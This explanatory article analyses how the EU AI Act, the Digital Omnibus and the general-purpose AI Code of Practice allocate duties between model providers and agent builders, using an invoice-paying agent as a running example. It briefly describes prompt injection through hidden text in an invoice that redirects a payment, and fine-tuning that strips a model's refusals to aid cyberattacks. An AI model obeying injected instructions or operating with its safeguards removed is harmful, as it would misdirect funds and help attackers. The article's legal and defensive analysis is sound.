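# What EU rules for general-purpose AI models require when the models are used in agents

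## Which EU rules apply to a model used in an agent, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the main ones running to August 2028. Most of its articles cover AI systems, meaning working products such as a customer-service chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and the requirements are stricter for products that could do more harm. Chapter V places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can perform many kinds of task and are used in many products.

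An AI agent usually falls under both sets of rules, because it is a product with a general-purpose model inside it. The Act does not define "AI agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the draft technical standards for the Act do not use it as a legal category either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act only in July 2026. They appear once, undefined, as an example of "emerging" technology in a list of codes for bodies that certify high-risk systems.

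On its public help desk for questions about the Act, the European Commission says that an agent takes in and processes input from its environment, then carries out actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls. An agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The existing definitions of model and system therefore cover agents, and the rules for both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

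### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm in the EU wants to automate payments to its suppliers. It buys access to a large model through an API (application programming interface), which lets the firm's software send text to the model provider's servers and get text back. The firm writes a program that sends the model the text of each invoice that arrives by email, along with an instruction and a list of tools. One tool looks up purchase orders, and another submits a payment to the bank. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one of these tools with particular values, such as a lookup of order 4471. The program runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. The model compares the amounts on the order and the invoice and replies with the next call, which may be the payment. This continues until the model returns a closing message or the program stops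 the process.

The model has no direct access to the bank account. It produces text, and the firm's software turns some of that text into action. Engineers call this software the scaffolding. It consists of the prompts, control loop, memory, tool connections and permissions. Where the law draws the line between scaffolding and model is a separate question, but the starting point is two definitions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model (from here on, a general-purpose model) as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different systems. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Under Recital 97, a model is a component and becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such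 as a user interface.

The company that developed the model and sells access to it under its own name is the model provider. The small firm is the agent builder, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", because it has built the model into its own system. The deployer is whoever uses the finished agent under their own authority in a professional activity. If the firm uses the agent only to pay its own suppliers, it is both agent builder and deployer. If it sells the agent to an accountancy practice, the practice is the deployer. A large developer that sells an agent running on its own model is both model provider and agent builder. The suppliers who send the invoices hold none of these roles, although they can go unpaid if the agent misreads a number.

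Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act binds providers that place models or systems on the EU market, even if they are based outside the EU, for example in California. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article in a marked-up text of the amended Act.

The firm's own duties are probably light. The Act's heavy duties apply to high-risk systems, chiefly safety components of regulated products and uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. Paying suppliers does not obviously fall into any of these categories. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that some 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all. The firm must still observe the Act's outright prohibitions and take measures to support AI literacy among its staff, and it has a duty of disclosure if the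 invoice agent deals with people. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, and its provider must design it to do so by default wherever contact with people is reasonably likely. An agent that emails a supplier to query an amount would have to make both disclosures.

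This could change if the firm markets its product differently. According to Mayer Brown, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance on high-risk systems, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. "Pays invoices" is a safer description than "handles any office task", which could include screening job applicants.

### Two tiers of duties for model providers

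Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

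Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models and their infrastructure secure. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly, tying it to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to large-scale effects, for instance on public health, public security or society as a whole. A model would not pose a systemic risk by paying an invoice twice, but it might by helping an attacker break into thousands of payment systems.

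Two thresholds of training compute define the tiers, both measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training). The Commission's GPAI Guidelines, which explain who owes the model duties, set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more than that will normally count as general-purpose if it can generate language or certain other kinds of content, such as images. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes this test. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the upper tier.

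A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP, and training one with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25.

The two thresholds differ in legal weight. The lower one is the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently. The higher one is in the Act itself, but it creates only a presumption, which a provider may contest, and the Commission can change the number. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold on other grounds, including autonomy and access to tools. Both thresholds measure the model's training, so the control loop and tool connections that the invoice firm writes don't count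 towards either. The firm can usefully find out which tier its supplier is in. If it has bought access to a frontier model, someone has had to assess that model for systemic risk. If it has bought access to a small model, it may get little more than documentation.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Articles 53 and 55 are brief, and a provider could meet them in many ways. The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 sets out one way in detail. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The process had more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission.

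The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright cover the obligations in Article 53 and are open to all model providers, while Safety and Security covers those in Article 55 and is relevant only to the few providers with models in the upper tier. The Transparency Chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a template for recording information about a model, parts of which go to agent builders. The Copyright Chapter covers matters such as ensuring that web crawlers respect paywalls and opt-outs. The Safety and Security Chapter is by far the most demanding. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a cycle in which the provider identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The provider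 must complete the cycle before release and give the AI Office a Model Report on the outcome.

Signing the Code is voluntary and, according to the Commission, creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Signatories gain predictability because the AI Office focuses on whether they follow the Code, and they do not have to defend a method of their own.

The legal protection a provider gets from following the Code is clearer now than it was in 2025. The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, giving it "general validity" in the Union. When the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025, Latham & Watkins interpreted the endorsement as having that effect. The Omnibus has since removed the power. According to its recital 41, such codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant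 a presumption of conformity". Providers may still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can find that a signatory has breached the Act even if it followed the Code. Following a harmonised European standard would give a provider the stronger protection of a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question.

Most of the large Western developers signed the code of practice. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission listed 28 signatories in April 2026 and 21 in September, after eight names were dropped and one was added. None of the eight was a major model developer, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still listed.

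xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and, as TechInformed reported, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused altogether. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", a statement that Euronews carried at the time. No Chinese company was on the first list, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on that of September 2026 either.

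A provider that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but it must prove its compliance differently and report to the AI Office how it intends to comply. Such a supplier still owes the invoice firm the same information under Article 53 as a signatory does, but the firm cannot hold it to the Code's more exact terms.

### The standing of the GPAI Guidelines

Unlike the Code, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (the GPAI Guidelines) address who counts as a provider of a general-purpose model. They are not legally binding, but the Commission says they set out its interpretation of the Act and will guide its enforcement. A company that departs from them should expect to have to justify its approach to the AI Office, and perhaps later to the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

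The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on scope of obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the same date and the official reference, C(2025) 5045 final. Mayer Brown's note of July 2026 dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another, but these dates are very unlikely to reflect a revision. The first is the right day with the wrong year, and the content Mayer Brown describes, including the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, matches what Latham & Watkins described in September 2025. The July 2025 text is therefore the one to use.

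### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas were due to apply. It postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the dates for model providers. Some official material, such as the Commission's help-desk answer on agents, still gives the old date of August 2026 for high-risk systems.

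| Date | What begins | Bearing on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy | Applies to the firm |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released from this date | The model provider owes the firm information |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties, with fines; disclosure duties under Article 50 | The agent must identify itself to people |
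| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | May affect emails that the agent writes |
| 2 August 2027 | Articles 53 and 55, for models released before August 2025 | Matters if the firm still uses an old model |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the Annex III areas | Matters if the agent moves into, say, recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Unlikely to matter |

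Between August 2025 and August 2026, model providers had duties but faced no fines, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

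The rules for high-risk systems won't apply for more than a year, and for some agents the wait is longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards (systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case). This exemption is generous for most software, but agent builders may find it harder to keep, since many of them replace the underlying model every few months and a new model could well count as a significant design change.

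## Does an agent's scaffolding belong to the model or to the system?

An agent's scaffolding belongs to the system. When the invoice firm writes a prompt, a control loop and payment limits around the model it has bought access to, it is building its own AI system, and the provider's product is still the model. No provision of the AI Act states this explicitly. The answer rests on a recital, an informal Commission statement and a fair amount of inference, and the provider of a frontier model must still consider scaffolding.

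Recital 97 of the Act (reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute) gives a user interface only as an example of what turns a model into a system. The invoice agent has no chat window, but the firm's program does an equivalent job by passing invoices to the model and payment orders from it.

The European Commission gives its preliminary view of agents in a help-desk answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which relies on the same recital. The answer says only that agents are "typically" systems with a general-purpose model inside, because people use the word "agent" for different things.

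The same site doesn't define the boundary more exactly. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* include the question of what distinguishes a model from a system and whether guidance will follow, but the answer quotes Recital 97 again and refers readers to guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

The question is hard partly because the Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) infers the boundary from how the Act uses the terms. A provider can place either a model or a system on the market, but only a system can be "put into service" or have a deployer, so the Act treats a model as something a company supplies and a system as something somebody runs.

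The Act also bases its definition of an AI system on one written for another purpose. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, said that its definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", but the EU used much the same words to decide which company owes which duty. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

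### The parts of the invoice agent

A formula that Hacker and Holweg take from a standard textbook on deep learning makes the division easier to see:

y = f(x; θ)

Here x is the input, y is the output, f is the model's architecture and θ (theta) is its weights, the numbers set by training. On the first turn, x contains the firm's instructions, the list of tools and the text of an invoice, and y is a request to look up order 4471. The firm's program runs the lookup, adds the result to x and calls the model again. Now y may be a request to pay. Over twenty such turns, x grows and y changes, but θ stays the same. Everything the firm has written either shapes x or acts on y.

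Sun and colleagues propose a test along these lines. An element belongs to the model if the system needs it for inference (producing outputs from inputs) and it changes during training and usually stays fixed after deployment. Under this test, the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. The system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. The test has no legal force, but it fits Recital 97, and Hacker and Holweg distinguish model from system in much the same way. Sun and colleagues apply the test to weights, prompts and retrieval databases. The other rows of the table below extend it to the rest of the invoice agent.

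| Part | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model | Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the agent runs |
| Model provider's system prompt | System | It is standing text that the model receives as input; the provider can change it without retraining |
| The firm's own prompt | System | It is also input, written by the firm for this task |
| Control loop | System | It is ordinary code that decides when to call the model again and when to stop |
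| Memory | System | It consists of stored records that the program copies back into the input |
| Tool connections | System | They carry the model's requests to the order database or the bank |
| Permissions | System | They determine which of those requests go through |
| Sandbox | System | It isolates the programs that the agent runs, without changing what the model produces |

The system prompt is harder to classify than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, requires a signatory to include the system prompt in its Model Report when explaining how it intends the model to operate. The AI Office therefore receives a text that is not part of the model under Sun and colleagues' test. The requirement presumably concerns the provider's own prompt, since a provider could hardly list every customer's prompt.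 Still, it shows that a provider can have duties regarding things outside the weights.

An agent with memory can appear to learn without any change to the model. Suppose the firm's program keeps a note of every supplier that has changed its bank details and shows the model the relevant entries. The agent gets better at spotting fraud, but only the model's input, x, has changed. For this reason, Hacker and Holweg treat retrieval, in which a program fetches documents and adds them to the input, as a system component. They also argue that if a document database counted as part of the model, a firm that added one could easily become a model provider and take on duties that the legislature didn't mean to shift so readily. Retraining the weights on past invoices would change the model, and can in some cases make the firm a model provider.

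Where the firm sets limits on the agent's permissions affects safety more than legal classification. The firm can write in its prompt that the agent must never pay more than €5,000 without approval, or it can have its software block any larger payment before the request reaches the bank. Both measures are part of the system, but the prompt instruction works only if the model follows it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists "privilege minimization outside the generative model" among the cybersecurity challenges specific to agents. This is work for the agent builder, because the model provider doesn't know the firm's suppliers or how much money it can afford to lose.

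Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the developers rather than with the underlying model because it found that components of the application had elicited the output. The case has no authority in Europe, but an agent builder whose own prompt provokes a harmful action may find it similarly hard to blame the model's supplier.

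*AI Agents Under EU Law* advises agent builders to begin by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This may be a better starting point than the boundary between model and system. An invoice agent that handles personal data about suppliers comes under data-protection law however the firm has arranged its code. If the firm extends the agent to judging whether individuals are creditworthy, the agent enters a high-risk category. The boundary matters more to the model provider, particularly when the provider supplies some of the scaffolding.

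### Scaffolding that the model provider supplies

Some model providers run tools on their own servers. Suppose the invoice firm turns on a hosted web search so that the agent can check whether a new supplier exists. When the model outputs a search request, the provider's servers run the search and return the results to the model, so the provider now runs part of the control loop and the firm receives only the finished reply.

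A search tool isn't part of the model that uses it. The Safety and Security Chapter lists the ability to use tools among a model's capabilities, and its example is interaction with hardware or software "that is not part of the model itself". But its glossary treats versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. A signatory must describe in its Model Report the versions it puts on the market, including differences in their systemic risks. If it sells access to a model both with and without hosted code execution, and the tool changes the systemic risk, the report must cover the difference.

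The hosted combination may also be an AI system, since it has a model, an interface and software that connects them to the outside world. Article 3(66) recognises "general-purpose AI systems" that other companies can build into their own systems. The provider would then be both model provider and system provider for the part it hosts. Hacker and Holweg consider the general-purpose category largely theoretical, because the Act doesn't impose materially different obligations on these systems than on other AI systems. The provider's control over the tool probably matters more. It designed the tool and can restrict it or switch it off, so it would have difficulty treating the tool as the customer's responsibility.

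An agent development kit leaves more of that control with the firm building the agent. The kit is a library of ready-made scaffolding, such as an agent loop, tool connectors and perhaps a routine that requires human approval for risky steps. The firm downloads the kit, adapts it and runs it on its own machines. The kit contains no weights, so it isn't the model, and without a model it isn't an AI system either. It becomes part of an AI system when the firm assembles its agent, and the firm is then the provider of that system, even if it wrote little of the code.

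Publishing a kit can still create duties for a signatory. The Chapter's examples of safety mitigations include "offering tools for other actors to use" against systemic risk, and techniques for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as communication protocols and incident monitoring. If the provider counts the kit's approval routine as one of its mitigations, it must document the routine for the AI Office. The provider would also be wise to assume that some builders will delete the routine.

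A provider can also train a model inside one particular scaffold, rewarding it for completing tasks with that scaffold's commands and file formats. The model then develops habits that suit this scaffold and may work less well with others. Sun and colleagues' definition still leaves the scaffold outside the model, because it covers only what is "necessary to use them for inference", and the weights can produce text without the scaffold. But a signatory's Model Report must describe the training method and the uses the signatory expects, and an accurate description of either would have to mention the scaffold. How the provider must test the model and scaffold together is a separate question, but testing the weights alone would provide little information about the product customers use.

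Some companies supply both the model and the finished agent. Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as a provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or another company's. A developer that sells an invoice agent running on its own model is therefore both the model provider and the downstream provider. Under Recital 97, it has to meet the obligations for models as well as those for systems.

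A provider has to meet the model duties even if it doesn't sell its model separately. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. An exception applies only if the provider uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are not affected, and the model carries no systemic risk. After release, a signatory must monitor its model as part of any system of its own that contains it, and the AI Office can supervise both the model and the system.

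### What a provider must foresee

The second recital of the Safety and Security Chapter can be read in two ways on how far a provider must look beyond its model. It begins by limiting the Chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Read strictly, this makes scaffolding the agent builder's concern. Other parts of the framework support this reading, since the Act's definitions prevail where they conflict with the glossary's, and signing the Code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, whose Article 55 concerns models. A provider that took this view would assess the model it sells and leave the invoice firm to assess whatever the firm attaches to it.

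Under the same recital, however, providers should take into account, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software into which customers may integrate the model and the computing power available when it runs, because these influence the model's effects. This is the basis for a contextual reading. The glossary's treatment of versions with different tools also supports that reading, as does the Chapter's list of systemic risk sources. The list includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of people using systems that contain the model, none of which is a property of the weights. The European Commission's text of the Chapter also requires signatories to keep a description of how their model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". A company that sells API access may know very little about how its model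 is used in those systems, while one that sells its own agent will know nearly everything.

In most cases the two readings lead to the same result. Suppose a bug in the firm's loop makes the agent pay every invoice twice. The Chapter doesn't make the model provider responsible for the bug on either reading, because the mistake is the firm's and the harm is far from systemic. Now suppose that the same model, given a command line and a loop that lets it retry after each failure, can break into banks' payment systems. A strict reader can't dismiss this as a problem with the loop, because the Chapter lists both tool use and offensive cyber skills as model capabilities. A provider that examined only single replies would miss a risk that comes from its model.

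When risks are unacceptable, the Chapter requires the provider to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and to add safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting API access to vetted users. A provider can do all of this to its own model or service, and nothing in the Chapter obliges it to inspect or repair the invoice firm's code. This also supports the better interpretation, which is that a provider must foresee scaffolding but is not responsible for how others build it. A provider that builds the scaffolding itself is responsible for that too, as the provider of a system.

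Readers could still disagree about groups of agents. A builder might link hundreds of copies of a model, each harmless on its own, into a group that can do something no single copy could. A strict reader would call that ability a property of the system. The Chapter lists interactions with other AI models and systems as a risk source, which favours the contextual reading. But the provider need consider only what is reasonably foreseeable, a phrase the Chapter doesn't define. It would be hard to call groups of agents in general unforeseeable. Hacker and Holweg describe them as the usual arrangement in practice, since agents with narrow tasks are cheaper to build, test and reuse.

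### The argument for overseeing orchestration

Hacker and Holweg call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer" because agents work in groups. Orchestration means coordinating several agents, including dividing up a task, choosing an agent for each part, passing information between agents, resolving contradictions, pausing for human approval and recovering from errors.

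Suppose the invoice firm replaces its single agent with one that reads invoices, one that matches them to orders, one that pays them and one that coordinates the other three. A forged invoice arrives with a fraudster's account number. The reading agent copies the number correctly, the matching agent finds that the amounts agree, and the paying agent treats the account as already checked. The firm pays the fraudster although each agent did its task. No test of the underlying model would have revealed the missing check. Hacker and Holweg conclude that assessing components in the abstract is not enough, that companies must test agents in the settings where they will operate, and that the Act's approach to general-purpose models "is not directly applicable to agentic AI".

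They also consider a new legal category of "GPAI agent", for agents that many companies build on, with duties adapted from Articles 53 and 55. One of their examples is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets worldwide. It fits none of the high-risk categories, and if it runs on a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the model provider may have no duty to assess such risks either. Assessing the agent once, at its source, would be more efficient than having every company that uses it do so.

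They decide against the category for now. They argue that most of the risk originates in the underlying model, where Article 55 already applies, and that new duties would burden the many small firms that build agents. Other EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability cover part of the remaining risk. They see "no major urgency" for reform, though they think the case for it may grow stronger as agents become less dependent on any one model.

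Their specific proposals for the AI Act are more modest than "fundamental shift" suggests. They want minimum review intervals and documented human oversight for autonomous agents in high-risk uses. They also want the law to make clear that a company that uses a general agent for a regulated purpose, such as medical diagnosis, takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. Because negotiators removed model providers from the cooperation duty in Article 25(2), they would give such a company a right to information from the model provider. All three proposals concern high-risk uses, so none would have helped the invoice firm.

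Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* gives a more concrete reason to look at the system as well as the model. Agent providers face only general cybersecurity requirements, and the attacks the Act lists, such as data poisoning, don't include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An invoice could contain white text on a white background telling the agent to use a different account. The cybersecurity requirements are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the invoice firm probably wouldn't have to meet even those.

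However, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes orchestration as the layer that people most often mistake for "the" guardrail layer. Orchestration can enforce only those requirements that software can judge from the information available while the agent is running. The control loop of an invoice agent can enforce a payment limit, for example, but it cannot determine whether the model could help someone design a weapon.

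A remedy applied to the system can also leave a problem in the model unsolved. Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy's data protection authority, which banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures to the product, but the data may have remained in the model's weights.

Rules for orchestration also depend on whoever writes the software to cooperate. A criminal who wants a model to attack payment systems will write a loop without approvals or logs, leaving only the safeguards in the model and the provider's service. Oversight of orchestration can therefore supplement the duties on models with systemic risk but can't replace them. It is more useful against ordinary failures such as the forged invoice, where one extra check between two agents would have prevented the loss. The Act has very few rules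 on such failures outside the high-risk categories.

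## When does an agent builder take on a model provider's duties?

Most agent builders never take on a model provider's duties. A firm that writes prompts, tools and a control loop around another company's model provides an AI system, and the model's developer keeps the duties for the model. A builder takes on those duties only if it changes the model so much that it becomes the provider of the changed version, or if it brings into the EU a model whose developer has clearly kept it out.

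### The one-third indicator

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, a company may turn a general-purpose model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.) The Act doesn't state how much change that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), or GPAI Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it makes a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it carries. The Commission drew on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

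To make this easier to apply, the Commission added an indicator, which is met when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute with a larger model, so builders who modify large models would have reached a fixed threshold sooner. The April 2025 draft had set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*.

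Suppose a builder wants a model to call tools more reliably. The original has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The builder trains it on another 500 billion tokens of tool use, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP:

(1.5 × 10^24) / (6 × 10^25) = 2.5%

The threshold is a third of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than thirteen times what the builder used. The builder is therefore far from becoming a model provider under the indicator, although it used 500 times the compute set as the draft's threshold. An ordinary fine-tuning job uses much less. If the invoice firm tuned this model on 10,000 invoices of 2,000 tokens each, it would use about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to train the original model.

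Builders often don't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If a builder can't be expected to know this and can't estimate it, the Guidelines instead use a third of the threshold for the model's tier. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

| What the builder knows | Threshold (FLOP) | Tuning with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
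|---|---|---|
| The original took 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Below, at 7.5% of the threshold |
| Compute unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below, at 45% of the threshold |
| Compute unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 | Above, by a factor of 45 |

The builder in the example is still below the threshold when the original model's training compute is unknown, but by a much smaller margin. Had it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be below the threshold if it knew the original figure and above it if it didn't. A model provider that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause a customer to exceed the threshold, which seems odd for a test of how much the model has changed.

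The compute that a builder must count depends on whether the model poses systemic risk. If it does, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate non-public training data, even for samples the developer discards. This matters for agents because training for tool use often means letting the model attempt a task many times and learning from the best attempts. A builder that generates a hundred attempts and trains on ten would presumably have to count all hundred. For other models, only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters counts. Compute used to test the finished model doesn't count in either case.

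The Guidelines also leave open whether the compute from successive rounds of tuning is added together, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Fourteen rounds like the one in the example would total 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Orrick advises builders to keep a running total, which takes little effort and would help if the rounds do count together.

A builder that fine-tunes a model through the provider's hosted service may not count as the one modifying it. Many model providers offer such services, in which the customer uploads examples and never receives the weights. A footnote in the Commission's Guidelines calls for case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor. If the provider counts as the modifier, the result is still the same model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model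 after the main training run as part of one lifecycle. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reaches a similar practical result, treating a company that builds on an API with modest fine-tuning as the provider of a system only.

### What the new provider owes

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. The company that tuned a model for tool use would have to describe the tool-call records it used and where they came from, but not the original developer's training data. A builder based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

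An agent builder's duties may start before the original provider's. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that, from 2 August 2025, the rules seem to bind anyone who significantly changes an older model, even though that model's developer has until August 2027 to comply.

The rule is much stricter for models with systemic risk. If a builder's modification of such a model exceeds the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The builder must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) also interprets the rule as requiring full compliance with the systemic-risk duties. The documentation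 under Article 53 can still sensibly be limited to the modification, but a builder can't assess the safety of its extra training without assessing the resulting model.

The European Commission's shorter question-and-answer page on the Guidelines says that duties after a significant modification extend only to documenting the changes and the new data. It leaves out the Guidelines' exception for systemic risk, so a builder working with a frontier model should go by the Guidelines.

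If a modification stays below the threshold, neither the Act nor the Guidelines specify who is responsible for the modified model, according to Orrick. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the original provider anything, so fine-tuning could introduce new biases or risks without anyone updating the model's documentation.

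### Can scaffolding be a "significant change"?

Scaffolding uses no training compute, so it cannot make a builder a model provider under the indicator, however much it adds to what the agent can do. If the invoice firm built a system that ran a thousand copies of the model for a week, it would still have used no training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists four techniques that raise capabilities while escaping training-compute thresholds: heavy use of compute at run time, significant fine-tuning, reuse of existing models (for instance by training a small model on a large one's answers) and model expansion.

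The compute threshold is only an indicator, however. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) treats "significant change" as the overarching rule and warns that the threshold may miss modifications that need little compute but alter a model's risks. The Code of Practice counts tool use among a model's capabilities, so a builder whose scaffolding greatly improves tool use might seem to have significantly changed the model's capabilities.

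This argument probably fails, because the change has to come from modifying the model, and scaffolding doesn't change the weights. Under the Guidelines, a company that integrates a model into a system may be the provider of the system, and modifications typically involve training on additional data. The duties also don't fit a builder that has only written a control loop, since it would have no new training data to summarise and nothing to put in a copyright policy. The Commission justifies shifting the systemic-risk duties on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee large modifications, but it expects that provider to foresee ordinary scaffolding.

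The question is still open. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed judging modifications by behaviour, comparing either the capabilities or the individual answers of the original and modified models. It did not settle how far system-level components should count. If testers gave the modified model its tools but gave the original none, a good scaffold could make the modified model look like a new one. Sun and colleagues object that proposals of this kind measure a change without first specifying what the model is.

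In practice, companies that build agents take the narrower view. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform lets banks and insurers build agents for work such as investment research and due diligence. The platform chains prompts, retrieves documents and turns questions into database queries, but doesn't alter the underlying models or train on client data. After taking a legal opinion, the company concluded that it wasn't a model modifier. It also concluded that it is usually only a distributor of the resulting systems, but this seems weaker because the Act defines a downstream provider broadly.

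The wording is more likely to cover changes to the weights that use little compute. A short fine-tuning run that removed a frontier model's refusals to help with cyberattacks might use a tiny fraction of a percent of the original compute and still change the systemic risk significantly. As the Guidelines are worded, the Commission could treat whoever did this as the provider of the modified model. The Commission's question-and-answer page, which should carry less weight than the Guidelines, suggests otherwise. It says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than one third of the original compute.

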